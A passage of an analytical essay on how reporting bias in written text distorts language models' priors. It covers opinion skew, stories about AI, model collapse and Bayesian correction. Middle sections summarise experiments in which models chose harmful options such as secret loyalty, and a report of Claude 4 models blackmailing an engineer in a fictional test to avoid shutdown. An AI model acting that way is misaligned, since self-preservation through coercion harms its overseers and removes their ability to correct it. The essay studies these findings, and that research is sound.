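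These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, and researchers took predictions directly from the models' probabilities. A recent assistant will easily answer that people breathe more often than they murder, but it might still include a murder if asked for a story about an afternoon in a small town. To find out how much reporting bias remains, researchers would need to test both the assistant's statements about the world and its stories.

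Odd judgements about events may also have causes other than reporting bias. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that systems based on language models judged the plausibility of an event inconsistently when it was described in more general or more specific terms. Reporting bias could explain some of these contradictions, but so could a failure to generalise.

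### Whose opinions does a model have?

The selection formula applies to people as well as to events. Suppose a country is split equally between two groups. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second support a policy, public support is 50%. But if the first group writes nine-tenths of the text, 66% of the written opinions will be favourable, and a base model that matches the text will express support 66% of the time. If post-training teaches the model to give its most likely answer, it will express support every time.

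*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was often as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The corpus alone can't explain this difference, so the lean users noticed in those assistants came at least partly from post-training.

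In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with survey data from 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. We would expect this if Americans and people like them had written most of the corpus. But without a matching base model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the resemblance came from the corpus and how much from the people who rated the model's answers.

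Researchers have since tried using language models in place of survey respondents, which raises a further selection problem. Writers seldom state their age, race or religion, so text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that models asked to speak as members of a group will therefore tend to misportray it. Their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compares four models with 3,200 human participants. For several groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own accounts. The models' answers also varied less than the participants' answers.

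The lack of variety probably has a different cause from the lean. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers as a persona were far narrower than its own estimates of public opinion, and Ansari's tuned models gave less varied answers than their base versions. Both results suggest that post-training narrows a model's answers, whatever opinions the corpus contains. Spending a lot of money on more diverse text might therefore do little to increase variety.

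### Does bias follow from the goal of modelling text?

Better sampling would not remove every bias that people object to. Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful biases follow from a language model's purpose. Developers judge a base model by how well it matches the distribution of human writing. To match it well, the model must capture much of what shaped that writing, including the writers' prejudices as well as their grammar and knowledge of physics.

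Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true at present. It is acceptable to use the colour of someone's work clothes to guess whether they are a nurse. But it is often unacceptable to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support it. According to Resnik, a language model learns all three statements as patterns in text, and nothing in its training objective separates them.

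The corpus is wrong about green bananas, but the statistic about nurses and dresses may be accurate. If so, even a perfect sample of human life would contain it, and the objection is to how a model uses it.

Resnik also offers a definition of bias in terms of a prior over outputs, held before the input arrives. A system is more biased the less its outputs depend on its input:

bias = 1 / KL(outputs given the input ‖ outputs regardless of the input)

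A system that ignores its input has an infinite bias. He then defines harmful bias by comparing the model's outputs with those it would produce if its representation of the input left out information that it would be wrong to use. He again takes the inverse of the divergence, which seems to be a slip, because a model that didn't use that information would have a divergence of zero and so an infinite harmful bias. The divergence itself would be a better measure.

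Resnik doubts that post-training can solve the problem. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model preserves the harmful patterns along with the useful ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a few raters and the company that instructs them. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models' outputs were positive about African Americans when the prompt asked about them directly, but still showed prejudice against African American dialect.

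These are good reasons to expect post-training to be incomplete, but they don't prove that it must fail. The penalty only discourages change, and if it is weak enough, the model can still change a lot.

One objection Resnik reports from reviewers and colleagues is that nobody has shown that models fail to learn the distinctions he describes. He concedes that he has no proof, but replies that the burden of proof lies on those who think models do learn them. Text does seem to contain some clues to these distinctions. "Male nurse" is a common phrase, while "a nurse who has never worked in healthcare" sounds like a contradiction, and many authors explain why it is rude to guess a stranger's job from her clothes. A good text predictor would learn these patterns, so the claim that models have no basis for the distinctions seems too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that log loss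 rewards a model for predicting both the prejudice and the objection to it, but does not reward it for acting on the objection.

Another objection is that there is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Resnik looked for systematic studies and found surprisingly few, but he argues that regulators of drugs and toasters require tests without waiting for injuries. He also accepts that his conclusion could change if, for example, developers stopped training on a huge and largely unselected body of text.

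### Stories about machines

Text about AI is an odd part of the corpus, because people wrote much of it before systems like the present ones existed. A science fiction writer in 1968 was inventing AI systems rather than choosing which real ones to report on, so the story isn't even a biased sample of how AI systems behave. The selection formula doesn't apply to it, because there were no such systems whose behaviour could fill in p_world.

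The formula does apply to reports about existing systems, and it predicts that they will overrepresent misbehaviour. If an assistant misbehaved in one conversation in 1,000, and people wrote about half of those conversations but only one in 100,000 of the others, 98% of the written accounts would describe misbehaviour. The balance of good and bad behaviour in the real corpus is harder to judge. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) claims that the actual examples of chatbots in pretraining text are overwhelmingly well behaved, but that expert discussion emphasises how easily users can manipulate them, and that writing about future superintelligent systems concentrates on the risk that they will turn against people. A model that has just learned it is an AI assistant could infer that its character is well behaved or badly behaved.

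Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on whether such text matters. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model used ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most documents about AI, about 9% of the total. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, papers and stories. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing the harmful option, and the other's showed them choosing the good option.

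The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions, drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in the second set, drawn from a textbook.

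| Training text | Harmful choices, questions covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues describe the result as an effect on the "alignment prior", the distribution over good and harmful behaviours that a base model draws from when it acts as a given persona. This prior is part of the learned distribution and exists before the conversation. The experiment shows clearly that text about AI can change it. The evidence that existing text about AI makes models worse is weaker and comes mainly from the second row. The word list also removed harmless discussion of AI, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents. They trained each model only once,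 so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between runs.

A simple count of good and bad examples doesn't explain the size of the changes. If a model's rate of harmful choices matched the share of relevant documents that show harmful AI, cutting that rate from 45% to 9% would take four new documents about good AI for every old relevant one. Adding the same number of documents about harmful AI should then have raised the rate from 45% to 89%, but it rose only to 51%. The starting rate may partly explain this. A model guessing at random between two options would choose the harmful one 50% of the time, so 45% may reflect confusion as much as a learned expectation that AI systems do harm.

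The training documents were also close to the test. For each question in the first set, about 2,800 documents of each kind described similar situations. The models also improved on the second set, so they learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format, and the harmful option always offered some advantage, such as power or survival. A model could do well on both sets by learning to reject the option that offered such an advantage. These results don't show whether it would behave as well during a long task with real tools, and models of this size are too weak to test that.

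After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap may have lasted because post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being tested. Most of its safety examples concerned users with bad intentions, rather than AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The model trained on text about harmful AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad examples leave a lasting prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

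The documents changed the base models more when they came late in training. Models given good examples only in the final 1% of training made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, nearly as low as the 13.2% for models given ten times as many throughout. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

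Anthropic has reached a similar view of its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think that safety training had covered chat but not tasks with tools. In their view, the model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

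This shows that new stories can change a model's conduct, but not that old stories caused the original conduct. Aspirin can relieve a headache, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. Removing science fiction from the corpus and training again would be a more direct test. The model that Tice and colleagues trained with little text about AI comes closest to this, and it still made the harmful choice in 31% of the covered questions. Kutasov and colleagues also got large improvements without changing the corpus, using only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas.

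A different objection is that stories may have little to do with the most serious risks. Power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system that acquired a goal through reinforcement learning could seek them even if it had read only about benevolent machines. Good examples in the corpus would make such behaviour less likely at the start of post-training, but power and survival would still help the system reach its goal.

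### Models reading models

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. Researchers add some of it deliberately, as Tice and colleagues did with 15 million synthetic documents in their experiment, and crawlers collect some from web pages that people wrote with an assistant. The record of how named systems behave is also growing. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that a model could come to act on what people say online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT", and that this text might influence it more than text about AI in general, although post-training would probably weaken the effect.

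Training on model-written text can amplify a distortion. Suppose 70% of human texts on some question give one answer and 30% give another. A model that matches them, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, gives the common answer 84% of the time. If the next model trains only on that output and is sampled the same way, the share rises to 97%, and the rarer answer soon almost disappears. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original distribution even when the temperature isn't lowered, because each finite sample misses some rare cases.

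Keeping human text in the mix makes the outcome milder because the rare answers don't vanish. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, likewise found that models did not collapse when developers added generated text rather than replacing the human text. When half of each new corpus in the example is the original human text, the common answer's share still rises from the 70% that people wrote to about 83%, where it levels off. Developers can't easily undo the increase if they can't tell which documents a model produced.

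## Can evidence or self-knowledge correct a distorted prior?

Evidence can correct a distorted prior if there is enough of it, if the prior gives the truth some probability, and if the reasoner correctly models how the evidence reached it. With written evidence, the last condition often fails because the evidence has usually passed through the same filters that distorted the prior. A language model can learn about those filters from text, since people also write about bias, but it may not apply what it has learned.

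### When data swamp the prior

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that enough data will make them irrelevant. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with two people watching the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic starts from Beta(1, 8) and gives heads a probability of 0.11, while the optimist starts from Beta(8, 1) and gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses in one simulated run, their forecasts for the next toss were about 0.635 and 0.647.

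They take much longer to agree about the whole sequence of future tosses. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, however complicated, started at 0.99 and was still 0.23 after 600 tosses. This gap would take about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01, by QuantEcon's approximation.

Two theorems make the reassurance precise. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian's posterior concentrates around the true value θ₀ of an unknown quantity. For any margin ε, however small,

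p(θ within ε of θ₀ | x₁ … xₙ) → 1 as n grows

Different values of θ must produce different patterns of data, or no amount of data could tell them apart. The theorem also allows exceptions, as long as the prior gives the whole set of exceptional values a probability of zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent who is certain from the start that θ is 0. Every other value then belongs to the exceptional set, so the theorem holds for this agent, even though the agent can never learn anything.

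*Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out that the theorem doesn't identify the exceptional values of θ. If θ consists of infinitely many numbers, there can be a great many exceptional values even when the prior seems well chosen, according to *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018). This is a concern for any prior over the sources of web text, because a handful of numbers could hardly describe those sources.

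David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the other theorem in 1962. It compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over endless sequences of observations. Suppose that P gives some probability to every event that Q considers possible, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

largest gap between P(A | x₁ … xₙ) and Q(A | x₁ … xₙ) over all future events A → 0

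If Q generates the data, P's forecasts therefore become correct. The proof uses the likelihood ratio Q(x₁ … xₙ)/P(x₁ … xₙ), which converges to a positive limit. Once further data hardly change the ratio, P and Q must assign those data nearly the same probabilities.

Absolute continuity is a demanding condition. If one person is certain that a coin has a bias of 0.2 and another is certain that it has a bias of 0.8, both consider every finite run of tosses possible, yet the gap between them stays at 1 forever. The theorem doesn't cover QuantEcon's own simulation, because the sceptic and the optimist both spread their probability over a continuous range and so assign zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65. A different theorem explains why they converge. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that forecasts of the near future can converge in many cases without absolute continuity, and users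 often need only those forecasts.

Shared evidence can also make people disagree more. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts who give a party a 5/12 and a 7/12 chance of winning an election. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert's estimate falls to 1/3 because that expert thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate, while the second's rises to 2/3 because that expert thinks it has nominated its stronger one. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Nielsen and Stewart prove that this kind of polarisation happens exactly when the evidence counts against the proposition for the person who doubted it more and in favour of it for the other.

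A prior affects how a reasoner interprets evidence, as well as what the reasoner believes before seeing it. Suppose a shopper writes that a shop's bananas were yellow. A reader who thinks people describe whatever they see will take this as a sign that the shop's bananas are usually yellow, while one who thinks people mention only surprises may conclude that they are usually green.

### A factor of twenty

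Reporting bias made the odds of a green banana 20 times too high, which raised the forecast from the true 10% to 69%. Evidence that moved it back would need a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of yellow, or

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

where each bit doubles or halves the odds. This is not much. A witness who reports colours correctly 95% of the time supplies nearly that amount with a single statement, since 0.95/0.05 is 19.

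However, evidence about one banana doesn't repair the prior. If the witness says that a particular banana is yellow, the distorted forecast for green falls only to 10.5%, about what a correct forecast would have been before the witness spoke. As more witnesses agree, both forecasts approach zero, and the difference stops mattering for most purposes.

Correcting the prior takes evidence about bananas in general, and the amount needed depends on the strength of the prior. Suppose the model's prior for the share of bananas that are green is Beta(69, 31), which has a mean of 69% and as much weight as 100 observed bananas. A random sample in which 10% were green would have to include 1,080 bananas to bring the forecast down to 15%, and 5,800 to bring it down to 11%. A user could correct the forecast much more quickly by stating in the prompt that 10% of bananas are green, if the model treats the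 statement as reliable and uses it.

This works for one question, but it's impractical for thousands, because each kind of event has its own distortion. Correcting errors of this size on a thousand unrelated questions would take about 4,300 bits of evidence, and the user would have to know the direction of each error. Someone who asks for a story about an ordinary afternoon relies on hundreds of frequencies, such as how often neighbours quarrel or a car fails to start. They don't name any of these frequencies, and if they could list them all, they would have little need for the model's prior.

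More text can make a model's forecast worse if it comes from the same kind of selection. Suppose a model starts with a correct prior, Beta(10, 90), and a search engine supplies 1,000 passing mentions of a banana's colour, of which 690 are green. If the model treats the mentions as a random sample of bananas, its forecast that a banana is green rises from 10% to 64%. The convergence theorems still hold, but the forecast converges to the frequency of "green" among colour mentions. The search would help if it found a wholesaler's stock count instead.

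### When is it safe to ignore what is missing?

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin identified two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that made some data go missing. First, given the observed data, the probability that a value is missing must not depend on the value itself. Second, the unknown parameters of that process must be independent, in the prior, of the quantities we want to estimate.

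Another banana example shows how this can work. Suppose that writers describe bananas at wholesalers much more often than bananas in shops, but in each place they are as likely to mention the colour of a yellow banana as of a green one.

| Place | Bananas | Green bananas | Colour mentions | Mentions of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesalers | 1,000 | 550 | 400 | 220 |
| Shops | 9,000 | 450 | 180 | 9 |

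If we pool the mentions, 39% are of green bananas, although only 10% of all bananas are green. But if we know where each banana was, we can estimate the green share in each place, which is 55% at wholesalers and 5% in shops. Weighting these figures by the number of bananas in each place gives 10%. This correction uses the location of every banana, including those nobody described, and a corpus rarely contains such information about what it leaves out.

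In the original example, writers choose what to mention because of the colour, so Rubin's condition fails. We can't work out their rule from the records. Even if we knew there were 1,000 bananas and writers had described 40 as green and 18 as yellow, the other 942 could be any mixture, so the true share of green could be anywhere from 4% to 98.2%.

As Wagner and Abend note, we can still learn about a distribution from biased data if we know how the two are related. If we know that writers are 20 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as of a yellow one, we can count each yellow mention 20 times. This gives 40 green to 360 yellow, or exactly 10% green.

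However, reweighting makes the 58 mentions only about as informative as 22 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for weighted samples. The estimate also depends on the factor we use, and if we wrongly believed that the factor was 10, we would get 18%. Reweighting can't recover a kind of event that nobody wrote about.

### Knowing a base rate and using it

The corpus contains some of the outside information that a correction needs. It includes censuses, stock counts and controlled experiments, as well as criticism of biased reporting. One line from a stock count can be better evidence about the colour of bananas than thousands of passing mentions. A model could therefore learn the distorted frequency, the true frequency and the reason they differ, all from text.

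Log loss does not push a language model to make the frequencies in its stories match the rates it states. After "She reached for the banana, which was", a text predictor does best if it matches how often passing mentions give each colour. After "The share of bananas that are green is", it does best if it matches the figures that people report. A perfect text predictor could therefore state a rate of 10% and also write stories in which 69% of the bananas with a stated colour are green.

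Jang and colleagues found such a gap in GPT-4o, which estimated American opinion more accurately than it reproduced that opinion in role-play. Stating a rate in the prompt isn't always enough either. Gupta and colleagues found that the models they tested without instruction tuning largely ignored a coin's stated bias.

Results on other kinds of error suggest which remedies might work. Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3 not to rely on prior knowledge, which helped with some tasks but hardly with others. Hu and colleagues had more success by putting the relevant facts in the prompt, as a good retrieval system would. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by changing the mix of training text.

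None of these experiments started from a known reporting bias, so they offer only indirect evidence about how to correct one. A more direct test could use activities whose true frequency is known from diaries in which people record how they spend each hour. Researchers could compare that frequency with the model's stated estimate and with how often the activity occurs in its stories about ordinary days. They could then put the true frequency in the prompt and see whether the stories changed.

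For a single quantity, a user can get around the problem simply by asking the model for the rate, having an ordinary program draw a colour at that rate, and telling the model which colour to write. This is harder for a whole afternoon in a small town, because the program would need to account for how the events affect one another.

### Beliefs with a suspect origin

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they learn that a belief came from something unrelated to its truth. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a harmless case in which he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and is a good reason for it. An explanation that provides no such reason is more worrying.

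Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses a worrying case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. He accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept it, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. He had chosen Oxford largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, which has no bearing on whether the distinction is correct.

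Vavova argues that influences of this kind can't always make beliefs irrational, because every belief has some in its history. But they aren't always harmless, since someone who learns that a hypnotist gave them a belief should clearly doubt it.

She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pets relieve patients' suffering. Afterwards, the researchers reveal that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data. A participant who found the data convincing can't reasonably argue that she must have seen a video without the cues because pet therapy works. If convinced participants were right 90% of the time without the cues and 50% of the time with them, her confidence should fall from 90% to 70%. These percentages are invented, but the example shows how evidence about the origin of a belief can matter without being evidence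 about pets.

Vavova's general principle is that we should, insofar as we can, revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stronger demand for independent reason to think we are not mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand for all their beliefs at once, because there would be nothing left to reason from. White is also suspicious of it, but by her account he concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to endorse our own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks her weaker principle avoids scepticism without that concession.

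The qualification "insofar as we can" matters for a distorted prior because, as Vavova points out, we generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected us. Suppose a model learns only that its information about bananas is distorted by a factor of 20 and considers both directions equally likely. The corrected figure would be 10% in one direction and 98% in the other. The average is 54%, which is not much better than the uncorrected 69%. If the model learns that writers favour green, it can correct the figure to 10%. A general warning that the written record is biased therefore helps little without details of the bias.

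A biased record also differs from hypnosis because it still depends on the facts. If more bananas were green, people would write about green bananas more often. A reasoner who discovers reporting bias should therefore try to find out how the record relates to the world, rather than discard it as they might discard a hypnotist's suggestion.

One objection is that any such correction is circular, because if a model has learned only from text, everything it has learned about writers' habits also came from writers. Vavova considers a similar problem for Cohen. In a psychology class at Oxford, Cohen might learn that charismatic teachers can sway their students, and have reason to think that this happened more at Harvard. He would not have taken the class if he had gone to Harvard, but what the class taught him doesn't depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction, so he can use it to assess his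 belief in the distinction.

Beliefs can therefore share an origin without depending on one another. A stock count and a novelist's remark about a green banana may be in the same corpus, but novelists' liking for unusual colours doesn't make the count less accurate. The objection is stronger when the same bias affects both the evidence and the correction. If newspapers reported only the stock counts with surprising results, for example, the counts would mislead as well.

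Vavova imagines an extreme version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have no independent ground for judging whether he was mistaken. Her principle doesn't require him to revise his belief, though she adds that error on such a scale is still something to worry about. This is a reasonable limit on what we can demand of a thinker, but it doesn't protect him from being wrong. Similarly, a Bayesian who is certain that a coin has a bias of 0.2 can be perfectly consistent, but will stay wrong forever if the bias is 0.8.

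### People have partial samples too

Human priors also come from a small and unusual part of the world. People grow up in one family and one town, and they hear about most other places through stories and news. Evolution may have inclined them towards some beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive, whether or not they were true. If we trust human judgement anyway, a biased training corpus is not by itself a reason to dismiss a model's judgement. For distant subjects, the written record may even be a better sample than personal experience. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4 estimated how long pharaohs reigned more accurately than people did.

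The comparison is weaker for ordinary life. Shoppers see hundreds of yellow bananas, whether or not anyone finds them worth describing. Where they shop also affects what they see, but it doesn't favour whatever is worth writing about. They can also choose a shelf without looking at the colours and count the bananas on it, so that colour doesn't affect which bananas they record. A model connected to a camera could do the same, so this limitation comes from learning from text alone.

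People's samples also differ. Someone who lives near a banana plantation and someone who buys bananas in a city will probably disagree about how many are green, and the disagreement may prompt both to look for an explanation. White argues that irrelevant influences worry us only because they point to such disagreement. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would be no more trustworthy. Language models trained on much the same web text have a milder version of this problem. If five of them gave green a probability of 69%, the other four would add little evidence to the first, because all five would have learned from the same mentions.
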